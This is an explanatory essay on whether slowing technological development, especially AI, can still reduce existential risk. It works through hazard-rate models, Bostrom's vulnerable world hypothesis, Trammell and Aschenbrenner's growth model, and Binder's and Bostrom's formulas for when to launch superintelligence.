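# Is it too late for slowing technology to prevent catastrophe, and what problems would remain?

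## What does it mean to say that slowing down would come too late?

Since at least 2000, scientists, philosophers and engineers have argued over whether humanity should slow the development of technologies that could destroy it. One objection is that it is too late, because people have already built, published or set in motion so much that slowing down cannot prevent disaster. People now make this objection mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), but also about nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change, and much of the theory behind it is general.

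Nuclear weapons show why the objection is plausible. The American and Soviet arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and nine states have nuclear weapons today, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). If all nine agreed to take twice as long over their next warhead designs, their existing warheads would remain. Slowing down affects what arrives next and when, but getting rid of existing weapons requires dismantling them. Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent," and even dismantling every warhead would leave behind the knowledge of how to build them again.

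That is hard to dispute. Whether it makes slowing down pointless depends on what "too late" means, and people use the phrase for at least four different claims.

### Four claims

1. Catastrophe is settled whatever anyone does. No slowdown, treaty or invention would now change the outcome.
2. Slowing is not sufficient by itself. It may reduce the danger, but something else has to happen as well.
3. Slowing is no longer useful, because it does not lower risk. Other measures might.
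4. Slowing is no longer achievable. It might help if it happened, but nobody can now bring it about.

Suppose a town lies below a cracked dam whose reservoir is still filling, and engineers plan to slow the rising water by closing some gates upstream. If the wall has already burst and nobody can get out of the valley, catastrophe is settled. If closing the gates gives a crew three more weeks to make repairs the wall needs to hold, slowing is not sufficient by itself, though the repairs may be impossible without it. If the hillside under the dam is sliding and will keep sliding at any water level, closing the gates is useless, but evacuating the town would still help. If the gates have rusted open, slowing is not achievable, however much good it would have done.

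The four claims are not fully independent. If a town will flood whatever anyone does, closing the gates will not save it. Likewise, if catastrophe is already settled, slowing is both insufficient and useless. But showing that slowing is insufficient or useless does not show that catastrophe is settled, and most of the confusion in the debate comes from assuming it does. Someone who points out that a slowdown would leave every warhead in place has shown only that slowing is not sufficient by itself. That is the weakest of the four claims, and it can be true even if a slowdown is the most valuable thing anyone could do.

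The claims also need different evidence. Whether slowing is achievable depends mostly on governments, companies and inspection. Whether it is useful depends on how risk changes with the pace of development, which is partly a mathematical question. It is very hard to show that catastrophe is settled, because one would have to know that every possible response fails, including responses nobody has thought of yet.

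### Slowing what, and for how long?

A slowdown can cover technology in general or a single field, and the case that it would come too late can be much stronger for one than for the other. Bostrom thinks a general halt is a non-starter because inventive activity would have to stop almost everywhere in the world. Success would also do great harm, since he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, meaning a complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, on a par with extinction. But he thinks it makes sense to discourage some specific research, such as work on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. Slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for that danger.

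This idea is a case of differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The approach can help even if people eventually build everything that can be built, because a vaccine is worth more if it arrives before an engineered virus than after it.

Proposals in the AI debate also differ in how the slowdown would end. A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable systems, after which work is expected to resume. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Under this proposal, if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

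A moratorium stays in force until society is persuaded to lift it, while a pause expires unless someone extends it. Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, supports a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public clearly backs it. Like many people, Hunt also calls this a "pause". The philosopher Toby Ord prefers a moratorium, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds it strange that some people worry a moratorium would never end, since people are unlikely to forget about a technology as valuable as its supporters believe AI to be.

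Pacing means continuing development at a speed that lets safety work keep up. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Anton Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, finds pacing more promising than a pause. Leicht regards a pause as a blunder because work would later resume from a worse position, but also complains that no one knows what pacing would involve in practice. This makes it hard to judge whether pacing would come too late, since nobody can estimate the effect of a policy whose speed limit and enforcement are both unspecified.

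### How risk adds up

Some of the disagreement is about quantities, and a small amount of mathematics makes it easier to follow. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk, written H, is the hazard rate added up over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an economic model of how technological progress affects human survival, use the standard formula that connects the two to the chance of survival, S:

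S = e^(−H), which is also written exp(−H)

To survive a century, humanity has to survive every year of it, so its chance of surviving the century is the product of its chances of surviving each year. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, that is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905. As the intervals get shorter than a year, the product approaches the exponential formula above. H can be larger than 1, so it is not a probability.

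If the hazard stays at 0.1% a year, H is 0.1 over a century and the chance of survival is about 90%. Over a thousand years, H is 1 and the chance falls to 37%. Over ten thousand years, H is 10 and the chance is about one in 22,000. A danger that most people would ignore in any given year is almost certainly fatal if it lasts long enough.

Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for the first century and halves in each century after that. Then H, the total hazard over time, is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ..., which never exceeds 0.2, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 82%. Long-run survival requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough that H stays finite, which is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner doubt that freezing technology at a dangerous level would be safe.

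The same arithmetic shows that delaying a reform reduces its benefit gradually. Suppose the annual risk is again a constant 0.1% over a thousand years, and some reform can cut it in half. If the reform comes at once, the chance of survival rises from 37% to 61%. If it comes after five hundred years, the chance, seen from today, is still 47%. The delay loses much of the benefit, but the late reform is still worth having. A point of no return would require something the simple model leaves out, such as a step that nobody can reverse.

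The four claims can be restated in these terms. Suppose that H is 2 on the present course, which gives a 14% chance of survival. If a slowdown lowered H to 1, the chance would rise to 37%, which is a large gain but not sufficient by itself. If H stayed at 2 despite the slowdown, slowing would not be useful. If a slowdown would lower H to 0.1 but no government could enforce one, it would not be achievable. Catastrophe would be settled only if H were very large under every course open to anyone.

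All these figures are illustrations. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the statistics of human lifespans to the whole species and concluded that too little is known to draw up a sensible mortality table for humanity. The formula is useful for checking whether an argument is consistent, but it cannot supply the hazard rate.

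### State risk and transition risk

State risk builds up with every year spent in a given condition, while transition risk comes from moving to a new one. A family living in a house with faulty wiring faces a state risk, because each year brings another chance of a fire. A patient who needs a general anaesthetic faces a transition risk, because the anaesthetic carries a small chance of death, and waiting until next month does not in itself change that chance. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It gives asteroids as a state risk, because the chance of an impact by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029, and suggests AI as perhaps the clearest transition risk.

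On a graph of survival over time with a logarithmic scale, a constant state risk is a steady downward slope and a transition risk is a sudden vertical drop. A transition with a 10% chance of catastrophe multiplies survival by 0.9, which adds about 0.105 to the cumulative hazard, H. About 105 years at a yearly hazard of 0.1% would add the same amount. So a person who accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe to escape a 0.1% yearly danger breaks even after about a century, provided that the transition does end the danger.

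A single technology can carry both a transition risk and a risk that accrues over time. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed them. That test ended the transition risk, but the danger of nuclear war has accrued every year since. It was lucky that American scientists made their mistake in a later calculation and not in the ones about the atmosphere. Bostrom notes that they predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo test of 1954 and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

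A slowdown does not directly reduce a state risk that people already live with, and it can lengthen their exposure if the remedy is a new technology. It can postpone a transition, but that helps in the long run only if people use the time to make the transition safer or decide against it.

### From relinquishment to the urn

The modern argument started in April 2000, when Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear bombs had required rare materials and the resources of a large government, and Joy feared that the new technologies would not. He proposed "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

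Within months, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* with a version of the "no longer achievable" objection. He argued that the developments Joy feared were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. But even if a technology is certain to arrive at some point, it may still matter a good deal whether it arrives in ten years or in fifty.

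Nineteen years after Joy's article, Bostrom made the worry more precise by comparing invention to drawing balls from a huge urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn no black ball so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and it cannot put a ball back once it is drawn.

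The central thought experiment is "easy nukes". Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could make one with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The physicist who discovered this could not persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If a government banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would discover the method independently. Many people would then be willing to use it to destroy a city, and there would be no practical way to collect all the glass and metal in the world.

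The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this to the claim that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from carrying out illegal acts, there is no dependable way to solve global problems when national security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. The threshold for "devastation" is far below extinction. It is the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

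A world can be vulnerable in ways other than easy destruction by individuals. A technology might give an advantage to whichever great power strikes first. It might lead millions of people to do slightly harmful things that add up to ruin, as a much worse version of global warming would. Or it might cause an accident that nobody foresaw. Bostrom considers four general responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, making policing far more effective, and making global governance far stronger. He expects restricting technology to give only limited protection, because some vulnerabilities would outlast any delay, but thinks it can still help to "buy a little time". Catastrophe is not certain either, since the hypothesis leaves open that the world might stabilise itself.

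Bostrom treats the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) describes the opposite view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. Nielsen assumed something like this for most of his life but now has doubts. One of his examples is an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in magnesium dust, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, so nothing in their experience would have warned them that, once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole surface alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. A good record is therefore weak evidence that future discoveries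 will be safe, and nobody can say that it is too late to avoid a discovery without knowing which discoveries are left.

### The argument in autumn 2026

By mid-September 2026, after a leading researcher at Anthropic resigned, the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown and China was calling the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, which corresponds to an H of about 0.7 in the notation above. That forecast is appalling, but it does not mean catastrophe is settled.

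Most of the public disagreement that autumn was about whether a slowdown is achievable, and how much of one. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) separates two plans. The first is to work for a global pause, hopefully lasting decades. The second is for use if that fails and the race goes on. The AI companies that take safety seriously would stop together for as long as their lead over the others allowed, perhaps two months or six, and spend the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend for them. Alexander says people in AI safety thought a global pause unlikely until about 2023, then grew more hopeful as ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI. So opinion on what is achievable has already changed once, within a few years and for political reasons. Since Alexander's second plan also includes a slowdown, though a very short one,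 the question is how many months or years of slowdown are achievable.

Amodei wrote about the subject again on 30 November, in a passage that Lifland quotes, saying that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Of the four claims, this makes only the one that slowing, here in the form of a halt, is not achievable, because "undesirable" is a separate objection. Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. A person could accept the first two and still agree that a halt would lower the risk of extinction. Lifland's answer is mostly about whether slowing down would be enough. Making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so a slowdown in one country would probably have to become an international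 one.

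## Would humanity be safe if technology stopped advancing today?

If technology everywhere stayed at its present level permanently, today's weapons would remain, and somebody might use them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner base a formal argument against slowing down on this risk. They argue that if any danger exists today, a permanent halt makes catastrophe certain eventually, while faster progress usually makes it less likely.

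The mathematics is sound, but whether it describes the real world depends on a few assumptions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample to one of them.

### Why a halt freezes the danger

The basic model uses A for the level of technology and δ(A) for the hazard rate at that level. It defines technology very broadly, so one level can include both the ability to engineer a virus and the ability to detect a new disease early. The model assumes that the hazard rate depends only on A and is always above zero.

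If A stops changing, the hazard stays at whatever positive value it has reached. Cumulative risk, H, then grows without limit, as in the earlier example of a constant 0.1% a year, and the chance of survival falls towards zero, though more slowly if the hazard is smaller.

Going backwards would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but as the world advanced again, people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisation and biotechnology a second time. With enough replays, one would presumably end in disaster. A world that stayed in 1924 forever would face only the hazard of that year, though in the model even that would eventually be fatal.

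### Why moving faster lowers the total

In this notation, cumulative risk is

H = ∫ δ(A(t)) dt

If technology always advances, it passes through every level exactly once, so the same total can be added up level by level. In a short time dt, technology rises by dA = (dA/dt) × dt, which means that dt = dA ÷ (dA/dt). Substituting this gives

H = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

Each level of technology adds risk equal to its hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend at that level. Faster progress shortens that time without changing any level's hazard rate, so the total risk falls.

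For example, suppose technology has to pass through three 50-year stages before it becomes practically safe, with yearly hazards of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1%. The cumulative hazard, H, is then 0.25, and the chance of survival is 78%. Doubling the speed halves H to 0.125 and raises the chance to 88%, while halving the speed lowers the chance to 61%. If technology stops in the first stage, the long-run chance of survival is zero because the 0.1% yearly hazard continues indefinitely, even though no other stage before safety has a lower hazard.

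In this model, progress would not be killing people in the faster world, because they would leave the dangerous stage sooner. But they might well conclude that it was, because they would see the yearly danger triple after 25 years instead of 50.

All of this requires the hazard to fall towards zero eventually. If it never does, H is infinite, and a temporary burst of progress doesn't change that. A permanent increase in speed can sometimes make H finite. If the hazard is 1/A, for instance, H is infinite when technology grows in proportion to time and finite when it grows with the square of time. But if advanced technology stays dangerous at every level, no speed is enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that, on the basic model alone, someone who speeds up technology to reduce risk is acting on "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

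### Is there a safe period ahead?

Many writers on the subject expect it to reverse. They think humanity is in a "time of perils", a limited period in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to prevent that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in their slides that people have defended this claim surprisingly little, given its importance.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is very high need a further assumption to explain why reducing it would be enormously valuable. They must assume that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive about four more centuries, and removing this century's risk would add only one. Reducing risk now has astronomical value only if later centuries are much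 safer. Thorstad finds the arguments for such a fall too weak, at least those that do not appeal to AI.

If the best reason to expect a safe future is that advanced AI will provide it, a permanent halt today would prevent it from doing so. But hurrying to develop advanced AI would rush humanity into what may be the most dangerous transition of all.

If Thorstad's doubts are right and the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe will eventually come whatever the pace of technology, but slowing down could still delay it for a long time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that, in the versions of their model where survival is impossible, stopping at a low and fairly safe level of technology can give civilisation a longer expected life than advancing quickly to a higher one.

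Whether that time is worth having is close to a question Ord (2024) asks in *On the value of advancing progress*: what happens if all progress comes a year early? Ord finds that the answer depends on whether humanity also ends a year early. Suppose humanity has ten years left and the quality of life rises from 1 to 10 over those years, for a total of 55. If progress comes a year early and the end stays where it was, quality of life rises from 2 to 11, for a total of 65. If the end also comes a year early, it rises from 2 to 10, for a total of 54, because people lose the first year and gain nothing in exchange.

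Advancing progress is good if an outside event fixes the date of humanity's end, and bad if progress itself brings that date closer. Ord thinks we know too little to say which is true, and recommends either finding out or trying to influence which kinds of progress come first. His argument assumes a zero discount rate, meaning that value counts equally whenever it arrives, as one reaction in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies* pointed out. Ord replies that discounting still allows a different argument for progress, based on impatience, in which people get good things sooner even if they get less of them.

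Ord's argument is consistent with the three-stage example, where faster progress also raised the chance that humanity never comes to an end. But it shows that this benefit depends heavily on there being a safe stage to reach.

### Would richer societies buy more safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting one is economic. In the second part of their model, technology sets the most that people could consume, and society decides what share of it, x, to keep. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard is

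δ = constant × A^α × x^β

where α and β are positive and β is the larger. Better technology raises the hazard and restraint lowers it. Because β is larger than α, a society that held its consumption steady and spent every further gain on safety could make itself safer over time.

A poor society has good reason not to give up consumption for safety. More food or better housing makes a large difference to people who have little, and the future they would be protecting is less comfortable. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In the model, society at first gives up nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. Past a certain level of wealth, it gives up more and more consumption, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve economists have proposed for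 pollution. It can occur even if people in the model care little about the distant future.

Survival is possible in the model only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a number usually written γ, which must be above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard still falls, but only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the cumulative hazard H to stay finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from the economic literature.

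In their simulation, the first year can be taken as 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks in roughly 25 years and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. These numbers come largely from values chosen to make the curve clear, so they are not a forecast.

In the simulation, slow growth can also be as fatal as no growth. With the same parameter values, humanity survives only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. Growth at any constant annual percentage eventually exceeds that pace.

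The wealth argument goes back to earlier work by Aschenbrenner alone. A post announcing the draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), warned that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity". An essay the next year, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), explained that faster growth makes people rich sooner, so they begin to pay for safety sooner, and the total risk falls.

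That first model, which became a working paper in 2020, divided the economy into consumption and safety. Its results depended heavily on how strongly each affected the hazard. If consumption raised the hazard much more strongly than safety work lowered it, catastrophe was inevitable. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a sympathetic review written in consultation with Trammell, advised readers not to change their views much because of the model, since equally reasonable assumptions could overturn most of its conclusions. One such assumption is that safety technology will become more powerful than it is now. The review did describe one result as robust, which is that richer people would want to spend more on their own survival.

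Wanting to spend more on safety does not mean governments will. Carl Shulman, in a critique quoted in the thread under leopold's post, objected that the model treats safety policy as one collective decision by the whole world, which was "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A world that decided this way would spend nothing on nuclear bombs for use in war. Real countries fear each other, and a country that fears conquest may build dangerous things however rich it is.

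A reply under *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* conceded much of this, but argued that countries underspend more because they neglect future generations than because they compete with each other. If the United States cared about foreigners as much as its own people, it might be willing to pay ten times as much to reduce the risk, but if it cared fully about the future, it would pay many orders of magnitude more. The response was that caring about the distant future can make rivalry worse. For example, when only America had nuclear weapons, some scientists recommended a pre-emptive war because they feared totalitarianism in the long run.

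Shulman's argument is stronger here, at least about weapons. Some of the richest countries in history built the nuclear arsenals that exist today. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in their later paper that bad enough policy could shrink or even reverse the benefit of speed. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, though they think it leaves out much relevant spending.

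### What if safeguards improve while technology stands still?

Their counterexample shows how such a reversal could happen. Suppose the hazard at time t is

A(t) ÷ (1 + t)²

The (1 + t)² represents policies and tools that improve over time, whatever happens to the rest of technology. If technology grows as A(t) = (1 + t)^k, where a larger k means faster growth and k = 0 means none, the hazard becomes (1 + t)^(k − 2). Its total over all future time, H, is 1 ÷ (1 − k) when k is below 1 and infinite when k is 1 or above.

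| Growth of technology (k) | Cumulative risk (H) | Chance of surviving indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 1 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2% |
| 1 or more | unlimited | 0% |

This reverses the earlier result. A permanent halt is now the safest of these paths, and fast enough growth makes catastrophe certain. This is because safeguards depend on the date rather than the level of technology, so faster progress brings each danger forward to a time when people are less prepared.

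Countries can reduce the hazard without new technology by dismantling warheads, inspecting each other's laboratories and setting up better emergency communications. But for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely during a permanent halt, these measures have to push the hazard towards zero fairly quickly. If it falls only as 1 ÷ (1 + t), where t is time, it still adds up to an infinite total, and the long-run chance of survival is zero. The same is true if the hazard falls by 90% and then stays constant, although humanity could expect to last ten times as long. People would have to keep improving their institutions more or less forever, and never forget what they had learned.

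Things could also get worse during a halt. *Safe stasis fallacy* argues that society would keep changing even if technology didn't. Its example is the campaign against nuclear power, which led people to burn more coal because demand for electricity kept growing. Similarly, existing weapons could spread to more countries without anyone inventing anything. The danger from a technology could therefore rise or fall even if the technology itself stayed the same.

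Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as technology. In the basic model, A includes everything, so a halt stops vaccines as well as viruses, and safety research as well as the AI systems it studies. Hardly anyone in the AI debate proposes that. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models something much closer to what supporters of a pause have in mind, in which the capability of AI systems is frozen while safety research continues, so the hazard falls during the pause. In one of its calculations, a year of such research reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. That figure is an assumption about how productive the research would be, and it could easily be too generous.

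### Would the danger fall once invention stopped?

Issa Rice, a commenter on leopold's post, objected that the original model would keep the hazard constant even if growth halted for a thousand years. Rice expected the hazard to drop to a low level, because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Rice started from Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 19% risk of man-made existential catastrophe over the next century, then removed the risk from unaligned AI and unforeseen technologies and some of the risk from engineered pandemics. That left a risk of between 0.3% and 4%.

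Trammell agreed that the model was a simplification, since some danger comes from experiments that might go wrong. But he pointed out that Ord's figure covers a century and comes mostly from things people have not yet developed. For illustration, he supposed that today's hazard is about 1% per century, most of it probably from sources such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. Stopping growth might then reduce the hazard from 1% to 0.8%, not from 20% to 1%.

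The reply answers Rice's claim about how far the hazard would fall, but it makes a halt look much better than the headline argument does. At a risk of 0.8% per century, about 2,800 years of stagnation would carry as much total risk as one century with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A comment under *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* makes the same point without numbers, arguing that if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better than going through the peak.

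Over an infinite future, advancing technology is still better than stopping if it eventually makes humanity safe, because an 80% chance of lasting indefinitely is better than no chance. But someone who mainly cares about the next thousand years, or who doubts that further advances would lead to safety, could accept all of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mathematics and still choose to stop.

### How fast is safest?

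In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state their conclusion more carefully. They write that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster development raises consumption and lowers cumulative risk, so there is no trade-off between consumption and safety.

This allows for danger from inventing as well as from what people have already invented (state risk). According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, faster growth increases the danger from inventing if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest speed is then finite, but it remains above zero if there is any state risk.

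In a simple model, let g be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1. The time spent at each level of technology is proportional to 1/g, so state risk adds a/g to H, where a is a constant. Suppose the risk from inventing adds b × g, where b is also a constant. As g approaches zero, a/g becomes infinite, so stopping for good is always the worst choice. H is smallest when g = √(a/b).

Suppose that a is 0.05 and b is 0.45. At today's speed, H is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61%. The safest speed is positive but only a third of today's. At that speed, H is 0.3 and the chance of survival is 74%. If the values of a and b were swapped, the safest speed would be three times today's. The theorem rules out zero as the best permanent speed, but it does not establish whether speeding up or slowing down from here would be safer.

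Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation forward. Popular accounts often miss this. 2PM concludes that pausing "merely increases exposure time", and *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, uses the 2024 version of the paper to suggest that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all.

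### What would a few years cost?

Catastrophe is certain only if the standstill is permanent. A temporary pause adds only the hazard of the years it lasts. At 0.1% a year, five years of complete standstill add 0.005 to H. If the chance of long-run survival was 65%, as in the simulation, it falls to about 64.7%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate an effect of similar size for the opposite case, in which a sudden ten-year leap forward in all technology raises the 65% by about 0.7 percentage points.

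Even that small increase in risk assumes that progress never makes up the lost time. If technology later catches up to its old path, cumulative risk in the model falls instead, as long as the hazard is still rising with technology. This is because the world spends a few years at a lower level of technology, with no extra years of exposure later. The reduction is tiny in the simulation, and it leaves out any danger from the catching up itself, which could be considerable.

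An AI pause also would not hold back every other technology. The model's main result is about speeding or slowing all technologies together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that differential technological development may well do more against pandemics than changing the pace of all research. Even if a five-year halt to more capable AI stopped every other field too, and added the full risk calculated above, lowering the cumulative risk of the eventual AI transition by 0.005 would offset it. For someone who puts H for that transition at 0.7, as Irving's estimate implies, that reduction is less than one per cent of the transition's cumulative risk.

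## When does delay reduce the total risk, and when does it only prolong exposure?

Even a small gain in safety can justify a pause of a few years, but a longer delay needs a larger gain because other dangers keep accumulating. Once safety work has removed most of the risk, each further year also removes less of it. Simple models of timing show when further delay would add more risk than it removes.

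### The waiting condition

In 2021, Damon Binder proposed one of the simplest models of when to launch superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes it as a trade-off between state risk and the transition risk of the launch itself.

Suppose humanity faces a background hazard of m a year from sources other than the new technology, such as nuclear war. Launching the technology carries a one-off risk of catastrophe, P, but a successful launch ends the background hazard. Until the launch, safety work reduces P at a rate of r a year.

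If people wait a little longer, safety work lowers the launch risk by rP a year. But something else may destroy humanity first, at a rate of m a year. That loss matters only in the cases where the launch would have gone well, which have probability 1 − P, so the cost of waiting is m(1 − P). Waiting raises the overall chance of survival as long as

rP > m(1 − P)

Calculus gives the same answer. If the launch comes after t years, the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

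S = e^(−mt) × (1 − P)

As t increases, the first factor shrinks at rate m and the second grows at rate rP ÷ (1 − P). The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal, which happens when P has fallen to m ÷ (m + r). The starting risk is not in that formula, so it affects how long people should wait but not how safe the technology should be at launch.

Suppose P starts at 20% and safety work reduces it by 10% a year. Launching immediately gives an 80% chance of survival, whatever the background hazard.

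| Background hazard (m) | Best delay | Risk at launch | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 0.2% a year | 23 years | 2% | 94% |
| 1% a year | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 2% a year | 1.8 years | 17% | 80.3% |
| 2.5% a year or more | none | 20% | 80% |

At a background hazard of 0.2% a year, there is about a 4.5% chance that something else destroys humanity during the 23-year wait, but the launch becomes so much safer that the wait is well worth it. At 2%, the best delay is under two years and adds almost nothing to the chance of survival. Above 2.5%, any delay lowers that chance.

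Slowing is therefore no longer useful exactly when rP is no larger than m(1 − P). This could happen because other dangers are very high, safety research has stalled, or the technology is already fairly safe. If P were 1% in the example with a 0.2% background hazard, people should launch because the technology would already be safe enough that they no longer needed a slowdown.

With the background hazard of 0.1% a year used in earlier examples and a launch risk of 20%, waiting reduces the total risk if safety work cuts the launch risk by more than 0.4% of its value each year. That is a small reduction, so someone who thinks delay is already useless has to believe either that safety research achieves almost nothing or that the world without the technology is much more dangerous than most estimates suggest.

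The condition covers only the next moment, so it can leave out a benefit that arrives later. Suppose safety researchers would make no progress for five years and then find a method that halved a 20% launch risk. With an annual background hazard of 0.2%, waiting for the method would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 89%, even though waiting would appear to achieve nothing in the first year.

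When r is zero, the model also gives the strange result that launching at once is the best choice even if P is 90%. Like the argument against a permanent halt, this result depends on counting only indefinite survival. Over one century, the chance of survival is 82% if we refuse the gamble and face a 0.2% annual background hazard, but at most 10% if we accept it.

Different people can also face different values of m. A government that sees a 2% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would calculate that it should launch at a risk of 17%. Humanity as a whole, with a yearly hazard of 0.2%, should wait until the risk is 2%. So a government could follow the formula correctly and still launch decades too early for everyone else.

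### Whose survival counts?

Bostrom takes this much further by considering each individual's risk of death. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient would still have the disease after refusing the operation, which makes this analogy different from the one critics often draw between AI companies and people playing Russian roulette, who would be safe if they refused to play.

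The disease in this comparison is mostly ageing. Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, or a mortality rate of 2.5% a year. If superintelligence went well, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years.

If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, and success meant 1,400 years of life instead of a certain 40, launching would give a longer expected life whenever the chance of failure was below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how much medical advances would extend life. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

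When people can also choose to wait, Bostrom's best moment to launch comes when

P = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is mortality before the launch and m₁ is mortality after a successful one. If nobody died after a success, m₁ would be zero and this would be Binder's formula. With the same 20% starting risk and 10% yearly safety progress as before, the best delay is now about eight months, not 23 years. People would launch at a risk of nearly 19%.

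The following delays come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in the version posted on the forum LessWrong.

| Yearly safety progress | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

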